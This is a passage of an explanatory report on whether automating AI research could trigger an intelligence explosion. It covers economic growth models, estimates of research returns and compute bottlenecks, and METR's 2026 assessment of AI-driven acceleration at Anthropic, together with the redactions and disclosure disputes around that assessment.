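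The argument does not depend on research coming in separate generations, which critics might call unrealistic because companies keep making small improvements to their tools while larger projects continue. Ord also considers a smooth version, in which today's progress depends on the level of technology some time ago. A fixed delay still rules out a singularity, however strong the returns.

### Doubling times and generation times

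Forecasters usually track doubling times, as METR does for its time horizon, but a doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the size of its gain. Suppose every round takes one year and multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and six weeks, and keeps falling towards zero. But each round still takes a year, so there will never be a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

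Rising growth rates are inconclusive for a similar reason. A growth rate that climbs by equal steps never produces a singularity, but many readers of the economic literature might call growth hyperbolic if an index of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third.

The choice of scale makes it hard to say whether AI is improving exponentially, but it matters less to whether progress would become infinite in finite time. A quantity can grow super-exponentially while its logarithm does not, but if one becomes infinite on a certain date, so does the other. What the scale measures can still matter, because METR's time horizon could become infinite without any singularity in ability.

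No measurement over a limited period can show whether a singularity lies ahead, because both of Ord's sums include all future rounds. A total elasticity above 1 today is some evidence of acceleration, but it is no evidence about a delay that may set in later.

### How short a round can get

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of what makes the system good at research. The gains from repeating this would probably run out soon without changes to the model itself.

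A minimum generation time prevents AI's capability from becoming infinite, but growth may still be very fast. Suppose the first generation takes six months to develop, each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and each improves AI by 20 per cent. Without a minimum, capability becomes infinite after five years. If no generation can take less than a month, development time falls to the one-month minimum after a little over four years, when AI is about 22 times as capable as at the start. Capability then grows exponentially, increasing almost ninefold a year, compared with 44 per cent a year at the original six-month pace.

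Ord finds a similar course plausible, in which growth starts at the pace of human researchers, accelerates as machines take over, settles at a much faster exponential rate and then levels off. The ceiling might come from physics, from a lack of data about some subjects, or from the weaknesses of neural networks or silicon chips. It could also be well below any ultimate limit of intelligence.

Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects progress to become literally infinite, so how long an equation stays accurate matters more than whether its curve reaches infinity. A hyperbola could fit closely while rounds are getting shorter, then badly overestimate progress once they stop getting shorter. Slower growth is not necessarily safe either. Ord notes that making research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, would bring many of the same dangers.

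### When a tenth of the work stays slow

Research may also contain work that no AI system can take over or speed up. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* how such work limits the output of the whole process. They model production, and in another version research, as a combination of many tasks, each necessary to some degree.

Suppose nine-tenths of the tasks become x times as productive and the other tenth does not change. In one simple case of their formula, total output is multiplied by:

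1 / (0.9/x + 0.1)

If nine-tenths of the work becomes 10 times faster, output rises 5.3-fold, and if it becomes 100 times faster, output rises 9.2-fold. Even infinite speed in that portion would raise output only tenfold, the same limit Thorstad used to argue against the intelligence explosion. Aghion and colleagues connect this with the economist William Baumol's observation that when some parts of the economy improve quickly and others don't, the slow parts take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth.

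The figure of ten depends on how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other, as long as there is some of it. The simple case above has an elasticity of 0.5. The table gives the largest possible gain from infinite productivity in all the other tasks.

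| Elasticity of substitution | If 10 per cent of tasks stay slow | If 1 per cent stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.67 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The share of work that machines cannot do is of little use by itself, because the limit also depends on the resources that go into the slow tasks. The calculation holds those resources constant. If people can do the tenth that machines cannot, and everyone whose work machines have taken over moves into it, each remaining task has ten times as many workers and the limit rises from 10 to 100. Extra workers would not help if the slow task were a chemical reaction or a clinical trial that has to run for two years.

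A limit on research effort would break the feedback loop in Jones's equation without stopping progress at once. In the explosive example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, if AI could raise effective research effort tenfold but no further, progress would become about four times as fast. It would then slow down, because nothing would offset the growing difficulty of research. By the time it returned to its original rate, technology would be about 32 times as advanced. People might well experience that as a revolution, even though the equation would no longer produce an explosion.

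The share of tasks that machines do can approach 100 per cent without growth accelerating. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady exponential rate, because the tasks still left to people always hold back the rest. But at an elasticity of exactly 1, they find that a singularity is possible when only half the production tasks and half the research tasks are automated. Jones has since pointed out an error in their published proof and credited the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.

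One argument for an elasticity of substitution below 1 between machines and researchers comes from the historical record. If machines could readily make up for a shortage of researchers, accumulating machines should produce explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even with no further automation. No such explosion has occurred, which is a good reason to doubt that past machines were close substitutes for researchers. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that can do a researcher's whole job.

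Higher intelligence might remove some obstacles but not others. Computers have become about a hundred billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power stations have improved modestly and thermodynamics limits their efficiency. Aghion and colleagues show that an explosion in machine intelligence leads to an explosion in output if machines can keep raising productivity in physical tasks without limit, but not if the laws of nature cap that productivity. They also distinguish two reasons why research gets harder. The first is that people have to spend ever longer learning what is already known before they can add to it. A machine that could absorb far more of that knowledge might escape this burden. The second is that the easiest ideas have already been found, which would still be a problem for the machine.

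Cunningham and colleagues list human judgment, computing power for experiments and good training data as possible bottlenecks in AI research. More money could ease some of them, since a company that earns more from better AI can buy more computers and data. But then the speed of the loop depends partly on how quickly suppliers can deliver.

### Explosive growth in the whole economy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive if world output in some year is more than 30 per cent above its previous peak. Output growing at 30 per cent a year doubles about every 2.6 years but stays finite, so growth can be explosive in this sense without a singularity.

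One of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments needs no new technology once AI can do human work, because companies could then buy additional workers just as they buy machines. They use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, enough computing power for one digital worker cost about $15,000. They calculate that the economy would grow by over 30 per cent a year if people invested at least a fifth of their income in digital workers and other capital. Many countries have reached that rate of investment.

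The result depends heavily on the cost of a digital worker. Under the same formula, people would have to invest about 46 per cent of their income if each one cost $50,000, and all of it at $150,000. Computing has become cheaper since 2023, which strengthens the argument. But the $15,000 covers only computing, and much of the economy's work also requires physical labour. If a digital worker needed an expensive robot to replace a nurse or an electrician, this argument alone would not show that growth would be explosive.

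Their other main argument adds technological progress. Twice as many workers and machines could produce about twice as much, and the larger economy could also pay for research that makes them all more productive. Growth is hyperbolic if the gains from research outweigh any shortage of things that investment cannot supply, such as land. Given their estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, growth keeps accelerating as long as those fixed resources account for no more than 32 per cent of production.

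The example in which a tenth of the work limits the economy to a tenfold gain gives a different result because it rests on different assumptions about the scarce part. Erdil and Besiroglu use an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough machines can make up for scarce land, and they let new technology improve the use of every input. The tenfold limit assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and a last tenth that never improves. Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions seem more reasonable over many decades, when engineers can redesign whole industries around a shortage, while those behind the tenfold limit seem more reasonable over a few years, when a factory without electricity sits idle. Since an explosion would happen within years, the short-run assumptions are probably more relevant to its early stages.

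Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and find that many of them leave open how much growth would still be possible. A limit on energy, for example, wouldn't rule out an explosion if the economy could grow a thousandfold before reaching it. They take regulation more seriously, although they think a lasting restriction would need worldwide coordination. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but caution that this estimate relies on using economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

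Epoch AI, where both of them worked, later built a simulation of how such a transition might unfold. *GATE* (2025) models a feedback loop between AI development, automation and the wider economy. Investment buys chips and research, which increase AI's effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). This lets AI take over more tasks and do them more efficiently. Output then rises, and part of it funds the next round of investment.

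Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest calculation starts with AI that can already replace a worker, fixes the share of income that people invest, and places no limit on how fast the economy can turn money into digital workers. In *GATE*, automation spreads gradually from task to task, a planner chooses investment to maximise consumption over time, and expanding too quickly raises costs. Users can change how well AI work substitutes for human work, how much computing full automation requires and how efficient hardware can become. They can also include a resource in fixed supply, such as land. The model can therefore favour either side of the argument, depending on its settings.

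Some of *GATE*'s simplifications lower its projected growth and others raise it. It leaves out all productivity growth that does not come from AI, including the wider technological progress behind Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument. But its standard version assumes a planner who directs the whole economy with perfect foresight. Real investors would have to commit trillions of dollars before they knew which tasks AI could do, so they would probably invest less, which an optional version of the model accounts for by adding uncertainty.

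## How quickly research gets harder

In all these models, the outcome depends on how much more research each improvement takes than the last. Economists have measured this for older technologies, where people did the research, and have begun to estimate it for software and AI.

### Chips, crops and medicines

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. If ten researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year, and a generation later it takes twenty to do the same, research productivity has halved.

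The best-known result in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is that the number of researchers needed to keep Moore's law going has risen eighteenfold. That number has doubled about every ten years, so the productivity of chip research has fallen by almost 7 per cent a year.

Research productivity has also fallen in other fields, at different rates. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose fairly steadily, but research to improve seeds grew much faster, so its productivity fell by roughly 5 per cent a year. In medicine, the number of new drugs per unit of research fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015. Cancer research, measured by years of life saved, became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. In the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research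 productivity has halved about every 13 years. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up study, Boeing and Hünermund (2020), which applied the same method to China and Germany and also found a decline.

Moore's law therefore depended on adding researchers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, increasing around two millionfold. If the industry had kept its research staff at the 1971 level, and research had got harder at the rate these figures imply, the number would have increased only about a thousandfold. This assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much. Kurzweil's and Solomonoff's equations leave out this growing difficulty.

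But the same figures show that chip research was extremely productive. Research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled 21 times, or about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. This ratio is the return to research, and in Jones's equation it equals λ/β. For the American economy as a whole, the ratio is only about 1/3.

If AI systems did all the research on AI software and the number of computers stayed fixed, progress would accelerate with a return above 1 (λ > β) and slow down with a return below 1.

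Chips would pass this test easily if denser chips immediately supplied more chip designers, without anyone having to build a factory. The economy as a whole would fail it. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues shows that progress does not continue at a constant rate by itself. It does not show whether AI research would speed up, because the return to research differs so much between fields and they did not study AI software.

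### The return to software research

*Estimating Idea Production*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), compared ways of estimating such returns. One example was Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose development is unusually well documented. They estimated its return at about 0.8, slightly too low for an explosion.

They also faced a problem that affects nearly all this work. Research effort and efficiency have both grown smoothly, so the data give some information about the ratio λ/β but little about λ and β separately. The return is 1.2 both when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 and when λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1. If efficiency starts by growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 9 years in the first case and about 46 in the second. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* similarly argues that an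 explosion in the whole economy that only just clears the threshold may take many decades to become visible in output.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on AI research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that if AI systems took over this research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. In a follow-up, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for the return, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

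Values across that range imply very different futures. When efficiency doubles, a company has twice as much effective research effort. If the return is 1.2, it needs 1.8 times as much to keep up the pace, so progress accelerates. At 3.6 it needs only 1.2 times as much, and progress accelerates quickly. At 0.4 it needs 5.7 times as much, so progress slows. A central value slightly above 1 is some reason to take an explosion seriously, but the range is too wide to rely on that value being above 1.

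### Whether researchers can replace experiments

These estimates treat research effort as one quantity, but AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people or programs to plan them. The economist Parker Whitfill wrote in a comment that, on the best available figures, from the news site The Information, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. If AI systems greatly increased the amount of thinking while computing power stayed the same, the effect on progress would depend largely on how easily thinking can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

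Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing can replace researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by buying much more computing per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should barely change that ratio.

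The baseline specification counted computing power. It gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would make researchers and computing power good substitutes, so a shortage of computers would not stop the loop. The other specification counted how many experiments at the scale of the leading models the computing power could run. Leading models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This specification gave an elasticity of about zero, though the estimate was slightly negative, which makes no sense as a description of research. An elasticity of zero would mean that a million extra AI researchers would add nothing without extra computers.

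Which count is better depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If training methods that improve small models usually improve large ones too, the simple count is more accurate. If they often fail at full scale, researchers have to test them there, and the other count is more relevant. The data cover only four companies over a decade, which is too little to tell which is the case.

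There is some evidence that algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for initial training by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the scale of the leading models. If so, a company that stopped adding computers might also gain less from better algorithms. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. With a fixed supply of computers, people or AI systems might look for methods that suit small models instead, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

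The elasticity could also change over time. Whitfill points out that AI labour might replace experiments well at first but less well later, as the amount of AI labour grows faster than computing power. In that case, an intelligence explosion could begin and then die out.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue for testing the question directly in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. One expensive design would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could start by asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

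### A threshold of 15 per cent

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the available numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their calculation has three steps.

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year. Research effort has also roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. If algorithms are 1 per cent better, it takes about 1 per cent more effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.
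2. Among published models, ten times the computing power goes with about 15 more points on the index. If better algorithms work like extra computing power, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, 0.065 of a point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 per cent. This means that one whole point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its whole research effort 15 per cent more productive.

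They estimated the actual effect with a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

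They consider the engineers' figure very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent a point over the same 16 points. People may also misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and faster coding speeds up only part of research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might do so too.

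However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been growing, so the current value could already be above the 15 per cent threshold. For example, if the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, each of the last eight would have added about 19 per cent. There is no evidence that the gain was this uneven.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, by Anson Ho, in which algorithmic efficiency across the whole process of building a model rises tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual effect. With Gundlach's figure of 2.5 for the leading models, the threshold rises to 18 per cent. So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on which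 published estimate of algorithmic progress is used, as well as on the engineers' opinions.

Research effort may also be growing more than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort had grown tenfold in a year while efficiency only tripled, the return would be below a half and the threshold above 30 per cent.

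| Input | Value | Basis | What companies could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | Estimates from published models, mostly up to 2024 | Computing power behind recent models |
| Growth in research effort | 3 times a year | An assumption based on staff numbers and chip supply | Spending on researchers, experiments and running AI systems |
| Capability from better algorithms | 15 points for a tenfold gain | Measurements for computing power, with an assumption that algorithms work the same way | Efficiency of the same algorithms at several scales |
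| Research effort from one more point | 9 per cent | A guess based on a staff survey | Trials comparing research with older and newer models |

The last input is the least certain and has the most influence on the answer. Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate it, based on what companies spend on running AI researchers. According to older estimates of the trade-off between better models and more computing, one more index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the same quality. If running them took up half of a company's research budget, one point would raise research effort by 7.5 to 15 per cent, and only the top of that range would just reach the threshold. If it took up a tenth, one point would add at most 3 per cent. No public figures exist for the actual share.

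In this calculation, Cunningham and colleagues left out the extra computers and data that revenue from better AI can buy, partly because those effects take longer. An estimate below the threshold therefore does not mean AI progress as a whole will slow down.

### When the easy improvements run out

Even if AI systems crossed the threshold, they might do so only for some kinds of research. Suppose a model depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Improving that process can reduce the total computing power needed by at most half. Some methods also have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the next obstacle.

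In a small test, METR gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The exact level at which they stopped means little, because the results came from a single run on a problem that people had already worked on a great deal. But the pattern matters for the equations, because a company can always buy more machine labour, and that labour may find only the easiest improvements.

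Running more AI agents in parallel may not make up for research getting harder. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with groups of agents and finds that adding agents speeds up many tasks but brings rapidly shrinking gains on harder problems. This corresponds to a low λ in Jones's equation. He acknowledges that few such experiments exist and that agents may learn to divide problems better.

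AI research may also accelerate on tasks that are easy to test while other abilities lag behind. A program can measure whether a change makes training faster, but no comparable test exists for good scientific judgment. Even if companies improved their algorithms' training speed at an accelerating rate, the resulting systems might still be mediocre at the harder-to-test work that most of the economy needs.

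### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published another estimate in November 2026, in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* Noah Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that they found AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

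The rising effort needed for each index point is good evidence against easy, automatic progress. It is weaker evidence against an explosion, because each point represents a multiplication of efficiency. If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, the index rises by the same amount each year and each point takes more effort than the last, yet the return to research is 1, the dividing line. Rising effort per point is therefore compatible with a return above or below 1.

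Eth and Davidson also accept that ideas are getting harder to find. That finding means only that β is above zero, not that it exceeds λ.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, expects AI systems to speed up AI research dramatically. He compares AI research with mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous open problems within a few years. Computers can check many answers in both fields, so AI systems can practise thousands of times. He estimates that once an AI system matches the best human researchers, it will do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it will work ten times as fast and never stop.

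The analogy with mathematics is strongest for the parts of AI research that a program can check quickly. It is weaker for experiments that occupy thousands of chips for weeks, because a proof needs no such equipment. If λ is 0.5, fifty times as much work would make research only about seven times as fast at first, and the gain could be much smaller if large experiments set the pace. But METR's guess that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research.

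## What is observed inside AI companies

The guess about Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A handful of companies do most of the research on the leading models, and outsiders usually have to judge its speed from the models those companies release and the figures they choose to disclose. For this assessment, Anthropic let METR see data on unreleased models and interview its staff.

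### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

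METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

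METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that is easy to check. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

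The result depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny gives a range across alternative methods of analysis from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's figures for the earlier period may be too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, which would make scores from the whole field a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

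The estimated acceleration also depends on the comparison period. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a more typical rate were a third higher, the same recent scores would represent an acceleration by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.9.

### The models nobody outside had seen

Much of the evidence for a faster pace comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Anthropic had already published lower estimates. Its September system card (the safety report issued with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and its later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR explained that its figure, 1.9, was higher because it included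 newer models. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 therefore comes at least partly from better data on the same change, and it does not show that research sped up that much within a few weeks.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's progress, once its internal models are included, doesn't fit the claim that the company made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue for that claim.

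In September, Naam made one of the better sceptical arguments when he looked for an explosion in the available figures and didn't find one. By his reading, models' performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat, even as companies said AI was doing more and more of their research. Epoch's public index had also risen at a steady rate since late 2024. This argument is now weaker because companies hold some of their best models back for months, and an index of released models can't show an acceleration until the models responsible for it come out.

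The sceptical reading still has some support. METR's estimate is based on test scores, whereas the OpenAI tasks that Naam examined come from actual research. Both findings could be right if models were improving much faster on tests than at research. METR acknowledged that its index covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement. The index also covered only one company, and Naam's figures for research tasks came from another.

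### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, because computing power was growing no faster than before. That growth could explain only the earlier pace of progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but said this estimate was very uncertain. It thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since.

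The 80 per cent figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the research as a whole. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, AI adds 0.8 of the old pace and other causes add 0.2, so without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. If the true speedup were only 1.3 times, AI would add about 0.24 of the old pace.

No experiment supports this division. Measuring AI's contribution directly would require knowing how much Anthropic would have achieved over the same year with the tools of 2024, and there is no comparable company that used only those tools. Better ideas, better training data or a larger staff could also have contributed, and some of these may themselves have depended on AI. METR's division is a guess, though it deserves more weight than most because METR saw much more than anyone else outside the company.

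Anthropic's researchers told METR that progress came mainly from people using AI, and that work AI did entirely on its own contributed little. METR concluded that AI did not yet make highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

In I. J. Good's argument, the machine designs its successor, whereas METR describes something closer to a research group with much better instruments. Such a group can improve its instruments faster as they get better, so the feedback loop does not require machines that work alone. But people remain a slow step in the loop, and the gain is limited by how quickly they can choose problems, judge results and decide what to try next.

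Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

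Part of the gap would exist even if the answers were accurate. If λ is 0.5 in Jones's growth equation, 12 times the research effort makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, and making progress 1.9 times as fast takes only about 3.6 times the effort. The employees' answers and METR's estimate are therefore closer than they appear, though they still do not match.

METR also looked for obstacles that might halt progress over the next twelve months and saw no evidence of a serious one in algorithms, computing power or data. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so readers can't tell which ones METR considered or why it dismissed them.

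### What Anthropic kept from the public

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list some of what was missing. METR said that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another analyst might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but outsiders can't check this because they can't see what was removed.

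Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, answered on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

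Both reasons are plausible, but also convenient for the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of the speed of progress and the company's position under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions Anthropic takes at each level of AI capability.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 gives a reason to want the evidence as well as the conclusion. It described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version, which METR had access to. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of 2 and said that this was more likely to be too high than too low, though a factor above 2 seemed plausible. From the private version's figures, METR calculated that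 one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public wording was accurate on the central estimate, but "about 2" would have given readers a better idea of what Anthropic believed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said Anthropic appeared to have crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

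In a review published in May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier risk report for the way Anthropic used a survey of its employees to argue that risk was low. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the way the survey presented them might have influenced the answers. Previous research had shown that people answer such questions badly. METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. The November findings make that objection look well founded.

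### What the companies report about themselves

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic described its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

The share of work that Claude leads does not show how much faster the work gets done. If that 26 per cent took no time and everything else went on as before, the whole would get done only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers also use Claude for the other 74 per cent, so the total effect could be larger, but the index does not measure by how much. It also does not distinguish routine tasks from the few decisions that make a new model better. Claude could lead a quarter of the work, as the index suggests, and still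 contribute little on its own to the most important stages of training, as METR found.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to release. More than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

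By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 days of agents' work for every eight hours of human work. In June, the agents' total was still below the human total. The median researcher who used coding agents consumed over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was more than $7,000 a day.

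If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a day of a researcher's, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of four times its research staff by August. But these figures measure effort and spending rather than results. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach counts as much as one that solves the problem, and cheap labour encourages people to try ideas they would once have rejected. The number of experiments per active researcher, which is closer to a measure of output, reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that computing power had become more available at the same time, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

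OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, using a scheme from Epoch AI. Agents increasingly wrote code, ran experiments and took over some troubleshooting from support teams, but researchers seldom gave them high-level planning. The company expects tasks that resist automation to take up a growing share of researchers' time and perhaps to slow progress. It also thinks computing power could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease. The economic models predict these effects when machines take over most of a process but not all of it.

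In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed none of that family's models at the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November and quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra meets that threshold and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an earlier internal model also qualified.

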